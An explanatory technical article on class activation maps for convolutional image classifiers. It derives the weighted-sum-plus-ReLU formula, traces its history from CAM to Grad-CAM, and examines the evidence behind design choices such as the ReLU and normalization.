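# Class activation maps as a weighted sum of activation maps passed through a ReLU

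## What is a class activation map, and what does the general formula say?

A class activation map is a heatmap, drawn over an image, that marks the regions that supported an image classifier's score for one class. The classifier is a convolutional neural network, a program that learns from labelled photographs to sort new ones into a fixed list of classes. Given a picture of a cat and a dog, the network produces scores for "Egyptian cat", "chow" and every other class on its list, but doesn't show where in the picture each score came from. A class activation map shows this roughly, one class at a time. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the technique, and many related methods have followed. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 papers that generate,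 refine or analyze such maps. A typical use is to check whether a network relied on the object itself or on a shortcut in the background.

Most of these methods use the same formula, a weighted sum of grids of numbers that the network already computes to produce a score.

### From an image to activation maps

A convolutional layer contains a set of filters, each a small block of learned numbers. Stanford CS231n's course notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the example of a 32 × 32 pixel color image, with three color values per pixel, and a 5 × 5 × 3 filter, which has 75 weights and a bias constant. The layer places the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number underneath it, and adds up the products and the bias. It then slides the filter along and repeats the calculation. The results form a two-dimensional grid called the filter's activation map, also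 often called a feature map. A high value in the map means that the patch at that position matched the filter's pattern well. Each filter produces one map, so a layer with twelve filters produces twelve maps. Each filter is usually called a channel, and A^k stands for the map that the k-th channel produces.

Later convolutional layers repeat the operation on the previous layer's maps. Between these layers, the network usually applies a ReLU, the function max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Pooling steps shrink the maps, for example from 32 × 32 to 16 × 16. According to Stanford CS231n, filters in the first layer tend to respond to edges or blotches of color, and filters in higher layers to whole honeycomb or wheel-like patterns.

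An activation map keeps the layout of the image because each of its values depends on a limited patch of the image and the layer uses the same weights at every position. The top left and bottom right values therefore measure the same pattern in different parts of the image. The map is coarser than the image, however. VGG-16, a network used in many experiments in this field, turns an image of 224 × 224 pixels into maps of 14 × 14 values in its last convolutional layers. Each value corresponds to a square of 16 × 16 pixels but depends on a larger patch, since each further layer widens the area that influences a value. A^k_ij is the value of map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of locations in a map, which is 196 here.

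The meaning of a single map is less certain than how the network computes it. Zhou and colleagues treat each map as a record of where some visual pattern is present, and *Feature Activation Map* (2023) likewise assumes that each filter captures one particular semantic feature. This is a useful working assumption, but ordinary training does not force a channel to respond to exactly one thing that a person could name.

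### Scores, softmax and gradients

At its far end the network outputs one number per class. This is the class score, or logit, and y^c denotes the score of class c. Logits can be negative and don't add up to anything in particular, so classifiers usually pass them through a softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p^c = exp(y^c) / Σ_d exp(y^d)

The sum runs over all classes d, and the resulting probabilities add up to 1. Calvin University teaches the softmax by analogy with turning skill scores into chances of winning. In *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* (fchollet, 2020), a worked example for the Keras programming library, a network scored a photograph of a cat and a dog at 4.61 for "chow" and 4.38 for "Egyptian cat", its two highest logits. The difference of 0.23 makes "chow" about a quarter more probable than "Egyptian cat". Each probability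 also depends on the scores of all the other classes, so p^c can rise while y^c stays the same.

The last quantity in the formula is the gradient, ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij, which is how fast the score of class c changes when one activation changes slightly. If the gradient at some location is 0.2, then raising that activation by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.002. For large changes this estimate can be badly off, because the rest of the network may not respond linearly. Backpropagation works backward from the score and computes the gradients for every location of every map in one pass, so they take little computation. The gradients for each activation map form a grid of the same size as the map.

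### The general form

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, define a class activation map as a linear combination of a layer's activation maps followed by a ReLU. In the notation used from here on:

L^c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c A^k)

The formula multiplies every value in each of the layer's activation maps A^k by a coefficient α_k^c, which may be negative and represents the importance of map k for class c. It then adds the weighted maps location by location, which gives one grid of the same size as the maps. The ReLU replaces the negative values in this grid with zero to produce the heatmap L^c.

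*Poly-CAM* (2022) notes that most methods in the family use this formula and differ in their coefficients. The original 2015 formula had no ReLU, although later papers often add one when restating it.

As a toy example, suppose a layer has three channels, each with a 2 × 2 activation map. The first channel responds to pointed ears, the second to fur and the third to a dog's muzzle. The coefficients for the class "cat" are 1, 0.5 and −1, respectively.

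| Location | A^1 | A^2 | A^3 | Weighted sum | After the ReLU | Divided by the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.78 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The heatmap for "cat" covers the left side. With coefficients of −0.5, 0.5 and 1 for "dog", the same three maps give a heatmap that peaks at the top right, with half that strength at the bottom right, a weak value at the bottom left and zero at the top left. The two heatmaps differ only because their coefficients differ. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (Jung and Oh, 2021) bases its argument on this point. The activation maps are constant for a given image and network, so the quality of the heatmap depends on the coefficients. The formula by itself therefore guarantees very little,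 because any list of numbers can serve as coefficients and will produce some heatmap.

### What the formula leaves open

The first decision in computing a map is which score to explain. It is usually the logit y^c and sometimes the probability p^c, but it doesn't have to come from a classifier. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) point out in *Grad-CAM* that their gradient-based method works with any differentiable output, including a word in an image caption or the answer to a question about a picture. Eshghi and colleagues add the outputs of object detectors, and the recent method Finer-CAM explains why a class scored higher than a similar class.

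Selvaraju and colleagues expect the last convolutional layers to offer the best compromise. These layers are late enough for the channels to respond to things like object parts, but they come before the fully connected layers found in many networks, where every unit draws on all positions and the spatial layout is lost. Most authors use the last convolutional layers too. Their maps are coarse, and this seems to matter. Zhou and colleagues compared the standard GoogLeNet network, whose final maps are 7 × 7, with their own version, whose maps are 14 × 14. When they drew boxes around objects from the heatmaps, allowing five guesses per image, the error fell from 49.3% to 43.0%. They attributed the standard network's higher error to its low resolution, but their version also had an added convolutional layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resolution. Some later methods combine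 maps from several layers. Users of common software also have to choose a layer, and the documentation of one popular library, pytorch-grad-cam's *Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision*, has a section on how to do so.

Most of the research has focused on the coefficients, which Poppi and colleagues define as either scalars or matrices. A scalar multiplies a whole activation map by one number, so it can change how much the map contributes but not the map's shape. A matrix holds a separate coefficient for each position and multiplies the map element by element, so a channel can contribute in one part of the image and not in another.

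The outer function can also vary. Eshghi and colleagues write the general form as L^c = h(Σ_k α_k^c A^k), where h is usually a ReLU or another non-negative function. People usually choose a ReLU because they want to see only the evidence in favor of the class.

### From the grid to the colored picture

L^c is still a small grid of numbers in arbitrary units. To display it, one normalizes the values, enlarges the grid to the size of the image, and overlays it on the image as colors. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) describes these steps as standard and leaves them out of the formulas, but they affect how a viewer interprets the result.

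Normalizing scales the values to the range from 0 to 1. The code by fchollet clips negative values and divides by the maximum. The software toolbox AiTLAS subtracts the minimum and then divides by the new maximum, which is the min-max scaling that Jung and Oh also use. The two methods give the same result whenever the ReLU has left at least one location at zero. When every value is positive, such as 2, 3 and 4, the first method gives 0.5, 0.75 and 1, while the second gives 0, 0.5 and 1, so a location with half the maximum support looks like one with none.

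Either way, the heatmap no longer shows the absolute size of the support. Every heatmap that isn't entirely zero has a spot at full strength, however low the class scored. Cai shows heatmaps for "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, on a picture of a cat and a dog. The network rated that class the least likely of all for this picture, yet some of the methods still highlight the animals. Two equally bright heatmaps therefore don't mean that the two classes had equally strong support.

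Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the heatmap with bilinear interpolation, which fills in new pixels by blending the nearest grid values. Enlarging a 14 × 14 heatmap to 224 × 224 pixels spreads 196 numbers over 50,176 pixels without adding information. The smooth outlines that make these pictures persuasive come from the blending.

Normalization has one convenient consequence for anyone comparing formulas. Multiply all the coefficients by the same positive number s. The weighted sum becomes s times as large at every location. Since ReLU(s·x) = s·ReLU(x) for positive s, so does L^c, and so do its minimum and its maximum. In the division s cancels:

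s·L^c_ij / max(s·L^c) = L^c_ij / max(L^c)

In the toy example, coefficients of 2, 1 and −2 for "cat" give 9, 0, 7 and 0 after the ReLU, and dividing by 9 gives 1, 0, 0.78 and 0, as before. Averaging the gradients over a map instead of summing them therefore makes no visible difference. The average is the sum times 1/Z, Z is the same for all the maps of a layer, and dividing by the maximum cancels 1/Z. Software results can differ slightly because some code changes the divisor. AiTLAS, for example, adds 0.0000001 to avoid dividing by zero when the whole map is blank.

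The rule applies only to a positive factor common to all the maps. A factor that varies from map to map changes their relative weights, and a negative factor makes maps that supported the class count against it, and vice versa. Adding a constant to every coefficient also changes the picture. For example, adding 1 to each of the "cat" coefficients gives the bottom right location, which was blank, a value of 0.16.

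### Where the main methods get their coefficients

Surveys commonly sort the methods by whether they use gradients, as Pham (2023) does in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability*. *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) further divides the gradient-free methods into those that perturb the input or the maps, those that use attention, and those that use principal component analysis, a statistical technique for finding the dominant pattern in a dataset. Shapley values appear in two entries in the table below. They come from game theory and divide a joint result among the contributors by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could have joined.

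| Method | Source of the coefficients |
|---|---|
| CAM (the original) | The classifier's own weights for the class |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients of the score, averaged over each map |
| Grad-CAM++ | A weighted average of the gradients, with emphasis on positive ones |
| XGrad-CAM | Gradients averaged in proportion to the activations |
| HiResCAM | The gradient at each location, without averaging |
| LayerCAM | The positive gradients at each location |
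| Score-CAM | The network's score for the image masked by each map |
| Ablation-CAM | The drop in the score after removal of each map |
| LIFT-CAM | Approximate Shapley values of the maps |
| ShapleyCAM | Approximate Shapley values of the locations, from first and second derivatives |
| Eigen-CAM | Principal component analysis of the maps |

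## Where did the weighted sum come from?

The weighted sum grew out of a change in how image classifiers turn their last activation maps into scores. In the early 2010s, most networks passed these maps to fully connected layers, which have so many weights that they easily overfit, matching the training images closely but doing worse on new ones. *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) replaced these layers with global average pooling. Its last convolutional layer produces one activation map per class, and the average of each map is the score for that class. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this network had a test error of 10.41%. The same network with a fully connected layer had an error of 11.59%, or 10.88% with dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting. Although the network was trained only on class labels, the strongest activations in the map for the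 correct class fell roughly on the object. Lin and colleagues suggested building object detectors on such maps.

Oquab, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Is object localization for free?*, aimed to locate objects from the start. Their network also computes a grid of scores for each class, but it uses the highest one as the class score. Training raises the motorbike score at the highest-scoring position if the photograph contains a motorbike, and lowers it there if not. The training labels listed the objects in each photograph but not their positions. On PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard set of cluttered scenes with 20 classes, the highest-scoring position located objects with an average precision of 74.5%. Always guessing the center of the image gave 50.9%, and R-CNN, a detector trained on hand-drawn boxes, reached 74.8%. However, the maximum gives only a point. When Oquab and colleagues extended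 the method to predict boxes and required an overlap of one half with the hand-drawn ones, average precision was 11.7%. They attributed this partly to high scores on distinctive parts, such as an airplane's propeller, instead of the whole object.

### Swapping two sums

Zhou and colleagues kept average pooling but gave up the rule of one map per class. Their last convolutional layer has 1,024 channels. The network averages each of the 1,024 maps, and a single linear layer turns the averages into 1,000 class scores. Let F^k be the average of map k and w_k^c the weight that connects it to class c:

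F^k = (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij

y^c = Σ_k w_k^c F^k

Putting the first line into the second gives a double sum, over channels and over locations. The order of addition makes no difference, so the two sums can trade places:

y^c = Σ_k w_k^c (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij = (1/Z) Σ_ij [Σ_k w_k^c A^k_ij]

The expression in square brackets gives one number for each location, and these numbers form the original class activation map, M^c = Σ_k w_k^c A^k. This is the general form with α_k^c = w_k^c and no ReLU. The last equation also shows that the mean of M^c is the class score. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum without the 1/Z, so in their version the values of the map add up to the score.

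A small example with two channels and 2 × 2 maps shows the two ways to compute the same number. The class weights are 2 for the first map and −1 for the second.

| Location | A^1 | A^2 | M^c = 2A^1 − A^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network pools each map before weighting it. Both maps have a mean of 1, so the score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1. Weighting and summing the maps first gives the class activation map, and pooling that gives the same score, (8 + 0 − 2 − 2)/4 = 1. The top left location contributed 8/4 = 2 to the score, and each bottom location subtracted 0.5.

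This division of the score is exact only because everything between the maps and the score is linear. A classifier usually adds a bias to each class score, and this constant belongs to no location. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero after finding that it had little or no effect on classification. The equation does not hold with max pooling. The score in the example would then be 2 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 6, while the values of M^c would still add up to 4 and average 1.

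The shares also belong to locations in the last layer's grid, not to pixels. A bright square marks where a detector responded, but the pixels that caused the response may lie partly outside the square.

The weights alone rank the channels by their importance for a class. Zhou and colleagues found the image patches that most strongly activated the top-ranked channels. For "Lakeland terrier" these channels responded to dog faces and body fur, and for "living room" to sofas, tables and fireplaces. They compared the network to a bag of words, in which each channel is a word and the class depends on which words occur. Different weights on the same maps also separate related classes within one picture. In a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat part below.

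### The cost of average pooling

Few of the popular networks in 2015 had the required ending, so Zhou and colleagues rebuilt three of them: AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet. They replaced the final layers, including any fully connected ones, with a 1,024-channel convolutional layer, global average pooling and a linear layer followed by a softmax. They then trained the new networks further on the 1.3 million training images from ILSVRC, the annual ImageNet competition, which has 1,000 classes.

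The table gives their classification errors on the competition's validation images. Top-1 error is the percentage of images for which the highest-scoring class is wrong, and top-5 error is the percentage for which the correct class is not among the five highest-scoring classes.

| Network | Top-1, original | Top-1, rebuilt | Top-5, original | Top-5, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 31.2 | 33.4 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
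| GoogLeNet | 31.9 | 35.0 | 11.3 | 13.2 |
| AlexNet | 42.6 | 51.1 | 19.5 | 26.3 |
| AlexNet, with two more convolutional layers | 42.6 | 44.9 | 19.5 | 20.9 |

Zhou and colleagues reported that classification accuracy fell by 1–2 points in most cases. The top-5 errors fit that range, except for AlexNet without the two extra layers. Top-1 error rose more, by 2.2 points for VGG, 3.1 for GoogLeNet and 8.5 for AlexNet without those layers. Adding them eliminated most of AlexNet's increase.

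In return, the rebuilt networks could locate objects without training on any hand-drawn boxes. For each of the five highest-scoring classes, Zhou and colleagues kept the heatmap locations above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. A guess counts only if both the class and the box are right. The rebuilt GoogLeNet had a top-5 localization error of 43.0% on the validation images. An older method, which uses the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, had an error of 50.6% on the original GoogLeNet.

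On the competition's test images the error was 42.9%, and choosing the five guesses in a better way reduced it to 37.1%. The improved rule took a tight and a loose box for each of the two highest-scoring classes and one loose box for the third. Zhou and colleagues called the 37.1% surprisingly close to the 34.2% error of an AlexNet trained on hand-drawn boxes. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because AlexNet is an older network than the one it used. A GoogLeNet trained on boxes had an error of 26.7%, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that their method still had a long way to go when compared with a network of the same design.

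They also tested whether average pooling was better than the max pooling that Oquab and colleagues had used. They argued that a map's average rises whenever any part of the object activates the channel, so training favors channels that respond to the whole object. The maximum depends on one location, so weak responses elsewhere don't affect it. A GoogLeNet with max pooling had localization errors of 57.8% (top-1) and 45.3% (top-5), against 56.4% and 43.0% with average pooling. Part of this gap arose because the max-pooling network was also slightly worse at classification. Among images with the correct class in the top five, average pooling still gave a correct box for about 66% and max pooling for about 64%, which supports the argument, though the difference is small.

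The technique also worked on data the networks had not been trained to classify. For photographs of 200 bird species, Zhou and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on GoogLeNet's pooled averages and used its weights as the coefficients. The resulting boxes matched the marked bird in 41.0% of images, compared with 5.5% by chance. Cropping the photographs to these boxes and training again raised species identification accuracy from 63.0% to 67.8%. Hand-drawn boxes gave 70.5%.

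### Grad-CAM replaces the weights with gradients

In mid-2016, the main restriction on class activation maps was still that the network needed global average pooling just before the output. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) noted this requirement in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, where they listed class activation maps among the methods that trace a score back through a network's structure. Anyone with a different network had to rebuild and retrain it, and the heatmaps then explained the rebuilt network instead of the original.

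Selvaraju and colleagues removed this restriction in October 2016 with Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. It computes the coefficients from gradients:

α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij

Each map's coefficient is thus the average of its gradients. These coefficients go into the general form, this time with the ReLU. The method uses the network unchanged, without further training, and needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass per image.

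For networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer, the new coefficients are the old weights up to a constant. The proof is short. In such a network,

y^c = Σ_k w_k^c (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij

Each activation A^k_ij appears in this sum once, multiplied by w_k^c/Z. The gradient is therefore

∂y^c/∂A^k_ij = w_k^c/Z

This is the same at every location of map k, so the average over the map is also w_k^c/Z:

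α_k^c = w_k^c/Z

Normalizing the heatmap cancels the common factor 1/Z. Selvaraju and colleagues reach the same result by summing the gradients over the locations, which gives w_k^c itself. So apart from the ReLU, the original class activation map is a special case of Grad-CAM.

In the example, Z is 4 and the class weights are 2 and −1. Raising any value of A^1 by 1 raises that map's mean by 0.25 and the score by 0.5, so the gradient is 0.5 everywhere in the first map. In the second map it is −0.25 everywhere. With these gradients as coefficients, the weighted sum is 2 at the top left, 0 at the top right and −0.5 at both bottom locations. Each value is a quarter of the corresponding value of M^c, so dividing either sum by its maximum gives 1, 0, −0.25 and −0.25.

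GoogLeNet ends in average pooling even in its original form, so the two methods should agree on it. Selvaraju and colleagues report identical localization errors for both, 60.09% (top-1) and 49.34% (top-5). Zhou and colleagues had already published the same figures for the network, although they drew their boxes at 20% of the maximum and Selvaraju and colleagues used 15%. The match may therefore not be an independent measurement.

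### Networks with more layers after the maps

VGG-16 has three fully connected layers after its last activation maps, with ReLUs between them. In such a network no single weight connects map k to class c. Selvaraju and colleagues describe their coefficient here as a "partial linearization" of the layers that follow the maps. To linearize a function is to replace it with the linear function that has the same value and slope at the current point. For a small change Δ^k_ij in each activation,

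change in y^c ≈ Σ_k Σ_ij (∂y^c/∂A^k_ij) Δ^k_ij

The linearization is partial because it covers only the layers after the maps. The earlier layers still compute the maps nonlinearly.

Backpropagation finds the slopes by multiplying the weight matrices of the later layers by the slopes of the activation functions between them. A ReLU has a slope of 1 when its input is positive and 0 when its input is negative, so gradients pass only through the units that are active for this image.

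A change to the example shows what this does to the coefficients. Suppose that a ReLU with a threshold now follows each pooled average:

y^c = 2·ReLU(F^1 − 0.5) − ReLU(F^2 − 3)

Both averages are still 1, so the score is 2 × 0.5 − 0 = 1, as before. The slope is 2 with respect to F^1, and 0 with respect to F^2 because the second ReLU is inactive. Dividing by Z gives Grad-CAM coefficients of 0.5 and 0, and the heatmap is 2 at the top left and 0 elsewhere.

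The coefficients now depend on the image, whereas in the original method the weights for a class are the same for every image. If F^2 exceeded 3, for example, the second coefficient would be −0.25 instead of 0. A coefficient of 0 also no longer means that the second map is irrelevant, because the gradient describes only small changes. Raising F^2 from 1 to 5 would lower the score by 2.

The heatmap also no longer divides up the score, since its values add up to 2 but the score is 1. The difference comes from the threshold of 0.5, which isn't tied to any location. In the linear version, the Grad-CAM values before the ReLU added up to the score (2 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1). So for a network like VGG-16, the proof of equivalence is a reason to try the average gradient, but it doesn't guarantee what the heatmap means. Fully connected layers also have a separate weight for each position, so the gradient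 varies within a map. Averaging discards that variation, which later researchers criticized.

Grad-CAM extended the method to more kinds of networks. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a network that writes captions, using the gradient of the caption's log probability. For a caption that mentioned a man and a pizza, the heatmap covered both and left out a woman nearby. They also applied it to networks that answer questions about pictures. When one network was asked the color of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap, the heatmap for the answer "red" highlighted the lower part of the hydrant, and the heatmap for "yellow" highlighted the cap.

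These are selected examples. For a broader test, they took 1,374 pairs of questions and images for which other researchers had recorded where people looked to find the answer. The rank correlation between these records and the heatmaps was weak but better than chance, at 0.136 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). It also measures agreement with people, and a network can use different parts of the picture.

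### Early evidence for Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues repeated the ImageNet localization test using Grad-CAM on the standard VGG-16. Its errors were 56.51% (top-1) and 46.41% (top-5), compared with 57.20% and 45.14% for the original method on the rebuilt VGG, so each method did better on one measure. An earlier version of the Grad-CAM paper reported Grad-CAM errors of 57.80% and 48.03%, worse than the original method on both measures.

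Localization error includes classification mistakes, and the standard network made fewer of them, with a top-1 classification error of 30.38% against 33.40% for the rebuilt one. Among the images that each network classified correctly on its first guess, Grad-CAM's box was right for about 62% and the original method's for about 64%. Grad-CAM's small lead on the top-1 measure therefore came from the better classifier. Its boxes were slightly worse, but users no longer had to give up three points of classification accuracy to get them.

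The test is also weak evidence of whether the coefficients are right. In a separate comparison of design choices, Selvaraju and colleagues replaced each gradient with its absolute value, so that a channel counting against the class was treated as counting in its favor. The top-1 localization error fell from 59.65% to 58.19%. They pointed out that most ImageNet pictures contain only one class, so a heatmap can do well by finding the object, whether or not it distinguishes one class from another. Using the maximum gradient in each map instead of the average barely changed the error, to 59.96%, while leaving out the final ReLU raised it to 74.98%.

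Heatmaps can also be starting points for segmentation, in which a second network learns to label every pixel. On PASCAL VOC 2012, Selvaraju and colleagues replaced the original class activation maps in an existing segmentation method with Grad-CAM maps from a standard VGG-16, which raised the overlap between predicted and correct regions from 44.6% to 49.6%.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness with occlusion, covering one patch of the image at a time and recording how the class score changed. A faithful heatmap should be bright where covering the image lowers the score. The rank correlation between the heatmaps and these changes, averaged over 2,510 images, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for the original class activation maps. The researchers concluded that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the network than the earlier methods.

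The ordering supports them, but both correlations are low, and occlusion is an imperfect reference. Grün and colleagues warned that a single-colored patch can affect the output unpredictably, because convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges. Patch size matters too. Selvaraju and colleagues tried patches from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 pixels and considered 35 × 35 a good compromise between sharp results and a smooth appearance.

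Another experiment is harder to interpret. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog, too slightly for people to notice, until VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to about 10^−20. Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the right animals, and the researchers took this as a sign of robustness. It shows that the activation maps still held usable information about the animals. But someone trying to find out why the network chose "airliner" would have learned little, since the map for that class seemed to highlight the background.

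### Guided Grad-CAM and the human studies

A 14 × 14 heatmap can show that a cat supported the class "tiger cat", but not whether its stripes did. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, an older method that shows pixel-level detail. As Grün and colleagues explain, guided backpropagation sends a signal from the score back to the image and blocks it at every unit that had a negative activation on the way forward or receives a negative value on the way back. Its pictures are sharp but look nearly the same for every class. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM heatmap to the image's size and multiplies the two pictures pixel by pixel. In the product for "tiger cat", the cat's stripes, ears and eyes remain and the dog disappears.

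The human studies in the Grad-CAM paper tested this combination, not the plain heatmaps. In the first study, 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw visualizations of photographs that contained two kinds of object, and had to say which of the two each visualization depicted. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would give 50%. Multiplying by the Grad-CAM heatmap thus made the classes easier to tell apart.

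The second study tested whether the visualizations help people recognize the better of two networks. The researchers chose photographs that AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16 had both classified correctly. They showed 54 workers a visualization from each network and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favoring VGG-16. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone, so most of the preference for VGG-16 appeared without Grad-CAM.

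Sharpness may explain some of the workers' preference. Grün and colleagues had compared guided backpropagation pictures from four networks and found that the more accurate networks produced more sharply focused pictures. The workers could have preferred the sharper picture without learning anything about how either network reached its answer.

Later work made this more of a concern. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the visualizations at each stage. A visualization that explains what a network has learned should change as the weights are randomized. The plain Grad-CAM maps did, but the results of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same however much of the network was random. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) concludes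 that the two guided methods are "essentially edge detectors".

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, arguing that the choice of task can confound such a test. It presents tasks on which guided and ordinary backpropagation do equally well in a modified version of the test. Guided backpropagation may therefore be more sensitive to the network than the 2018 result suggests. Even so, the fine detail in a Guided Grad-CAM picture is poor evidence of what a network has learned, and the results of the human studies don't carry over to plain Grad-CAM.

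### The doctor and nurse classifier

The best-known application in the Grad-CAM paper used the plain heatmaps to find a fault in a network. Selvaraju and colleagues took a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further to tell doctors from nurses. They took the training and validation pictures from the top 250 relevant image search results for each word. The network did well on the validation pictures but was only 82% accurate on a test set with a balanced mix of men and women. It misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors.

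The heatmaps were bright on faces and hairstyles, so the researchers checked the search results, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and trained the network again. Accuracy on the balanced test set rose to 90%. In the examples they show, the new heatmaps fell on white coats, stethoscopes and the short sleeves of nurses' uniforms.

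The heatmaps alone could not have established that the network relied on gender, because a face also shows age and expression. They helped identify what to investigate, but the evidence came from the count of the search results and the second round of training. The errors on female doctors and male nurses in the balanced test set would also have pointed to the same fault without any heatmap.

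## Why is there a ReLU, and what does it discard?

The original class activation map of Zhou and colleagues had no ReLU, so it could contain negative values, which counted toward the class score like any others. Grad-CAM added the ReLU in 2016. Some later papers, such as *Poly-CAM*, mistakenly credit Zhou and colleagues with a formula that includes it.

### The reason for adding it

Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU to show only features with a positive influence on the class, which they described as pixels whose intensity should increase to raise y^c. They thought negative locations probably belong to other classes. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, for example, the dog's muzzle may lower the score for "cat", so a map for "cat" should leave it out.

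The description in terms of intensity doesn't quite fit the formula, although Poppi and colleagues repeat it. Each term of the sum multiplies a coefficient by the current activation, so it measures existing support. Whether more activation would raise the score depends only on the coefficient. In the earlier two-map example, with class weights of 2 and −1, the top right location has a value of 0, yet raising the first map there by 1 would raise the score by 0.5.

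The guess that negative values come from other classes is plausible, but a background that is rare in training pictures of the class could also produce them.

### What the localization test measured

The main evidence for the ReLU is the ImageNet localization test, in which leaving it out raised Grad-CAM's top-1 error from 59.65% to 74.98%. Selvaraju and colleagues argued that negative values indicate confusion between several classes in one picture, so suppressing them improves localization. But most ImageNet pictures contain only one class, so such confusion is unlikely to explain a 15-point gap.

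The cutoff for drawing boxes, 15% of the map's maximum, suggests another explanation. If the cutoff is applied to the raw values, it excludes every negative location with or without the ReLU. The ReLU would then change only the interpolated values. Halfway between neighbors of 8 and −2, interpolation gives 3, but it gives 4 if the ReLU has already changed the −2 to 0.

Min-max scaling turns the weighted sum in the two-map example from 8, 0, −2 and −2 into 1, 0.2, 0 and 0. The top right location now passes the 15% cutoff, although it holds no evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues don't describe how they scaled the unclipped maps, so applying this to their result is conjecture.

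Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) found in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* that a few very low values can raise the rest of a min-max scaled map so much that the box covers almost the whole picture. They compared this scaling with division by the maximum, which in effect ignores negative values. For the original class activation maps, averaged over three networks, division by the maximum increased the localization score from 62.4 to 63.5 on ImageNet and from 61.1 to 62.4 on bird photographs.

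These gains are much smaller than 15 points, perhaps because Kim and colleagues used the best cutoff for each method instead of a fixed one. They got better results on both datasets, 64.2 and 64.3, by subtracting a low percentile of each map's values and discarding whatever fell below it. On a third dataset, dividing by the maximum still scored higher. So cutting at zero, though convenient, does not always produce the best boxes.

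In the version with absolute gradients, the outer ReLU has no effect. The coefficients can't be negative, and neither can the activations, because Grad-CAM takes them after a ReLU inside the network. Their weighted sum is therefore never negative. This version produced slightly better boxes than standard Grad-CAM, but Selvaraju and colleagues thought its maps looked a bit worse.

The test compares the heatmap with boxes that people drew, not with anything the network computed. It therefore shows that negative values can make the heatmap's boxes less accurate, but not that setting them to zero makes the heatmap more faithful to the network.

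### Evidence that disappears

In the two-map example, the mean of the weighted sum is the class score, 1. The ReLU changes the map to 8, 0, 0 and 0, which has a mean of 2. The mean no longer equals the class score because the ReLU sets the negative values, which are evidence against the class, to zero.

If the activations in the second map double, the score falls from 1 to 0, but the heatmap stays the same. A viewer also can't distinguish the top right location, where neither channel was active, from the bottom two, where the activations counted against the class.

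Sometimes the ReLU sets the whole map to zero. In the PyTorch forum thread *GradCam - Zero output*, a user asked about an all-zero Grad-CAM map. One reply suggested that the gradients for the class might be mostly negative, possibly because the output had saturated, and recommended inspecting the gradients and activations separately. A blank heatmap therefore doesn't mean that the image had no effect on the network's output.

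The ReLU may discard more from an early-layer heatmap than from a last-layer one. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) measured the positive and negative contributions of each channel in ResNet-50, a 50-layer network. In early layers, the sizes of the two were strongly correlated, so a channel that raised the output a lot in some places also tended to lower it a lot in others. The correlation weakened in later layers. However, the study measured single channels, not the weighted sum that the ReLU is applied to.

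### Clipping before or after the sum

Grad-CAM applies the ReLU after adding the weighted maps. Applying it to each weighted map first gives a different formula:

ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c A^k) ≤ Σ_k ReLU(α_k^c A^k)

In the left-hand expression, channels can cancel each other at a location, but in the right-hand one they can't, because the ReLU removes the negative terms before the addition. If all the activations are non-negative, the right-hand expression is equivalent to dropping every channel with a negative coefficient.

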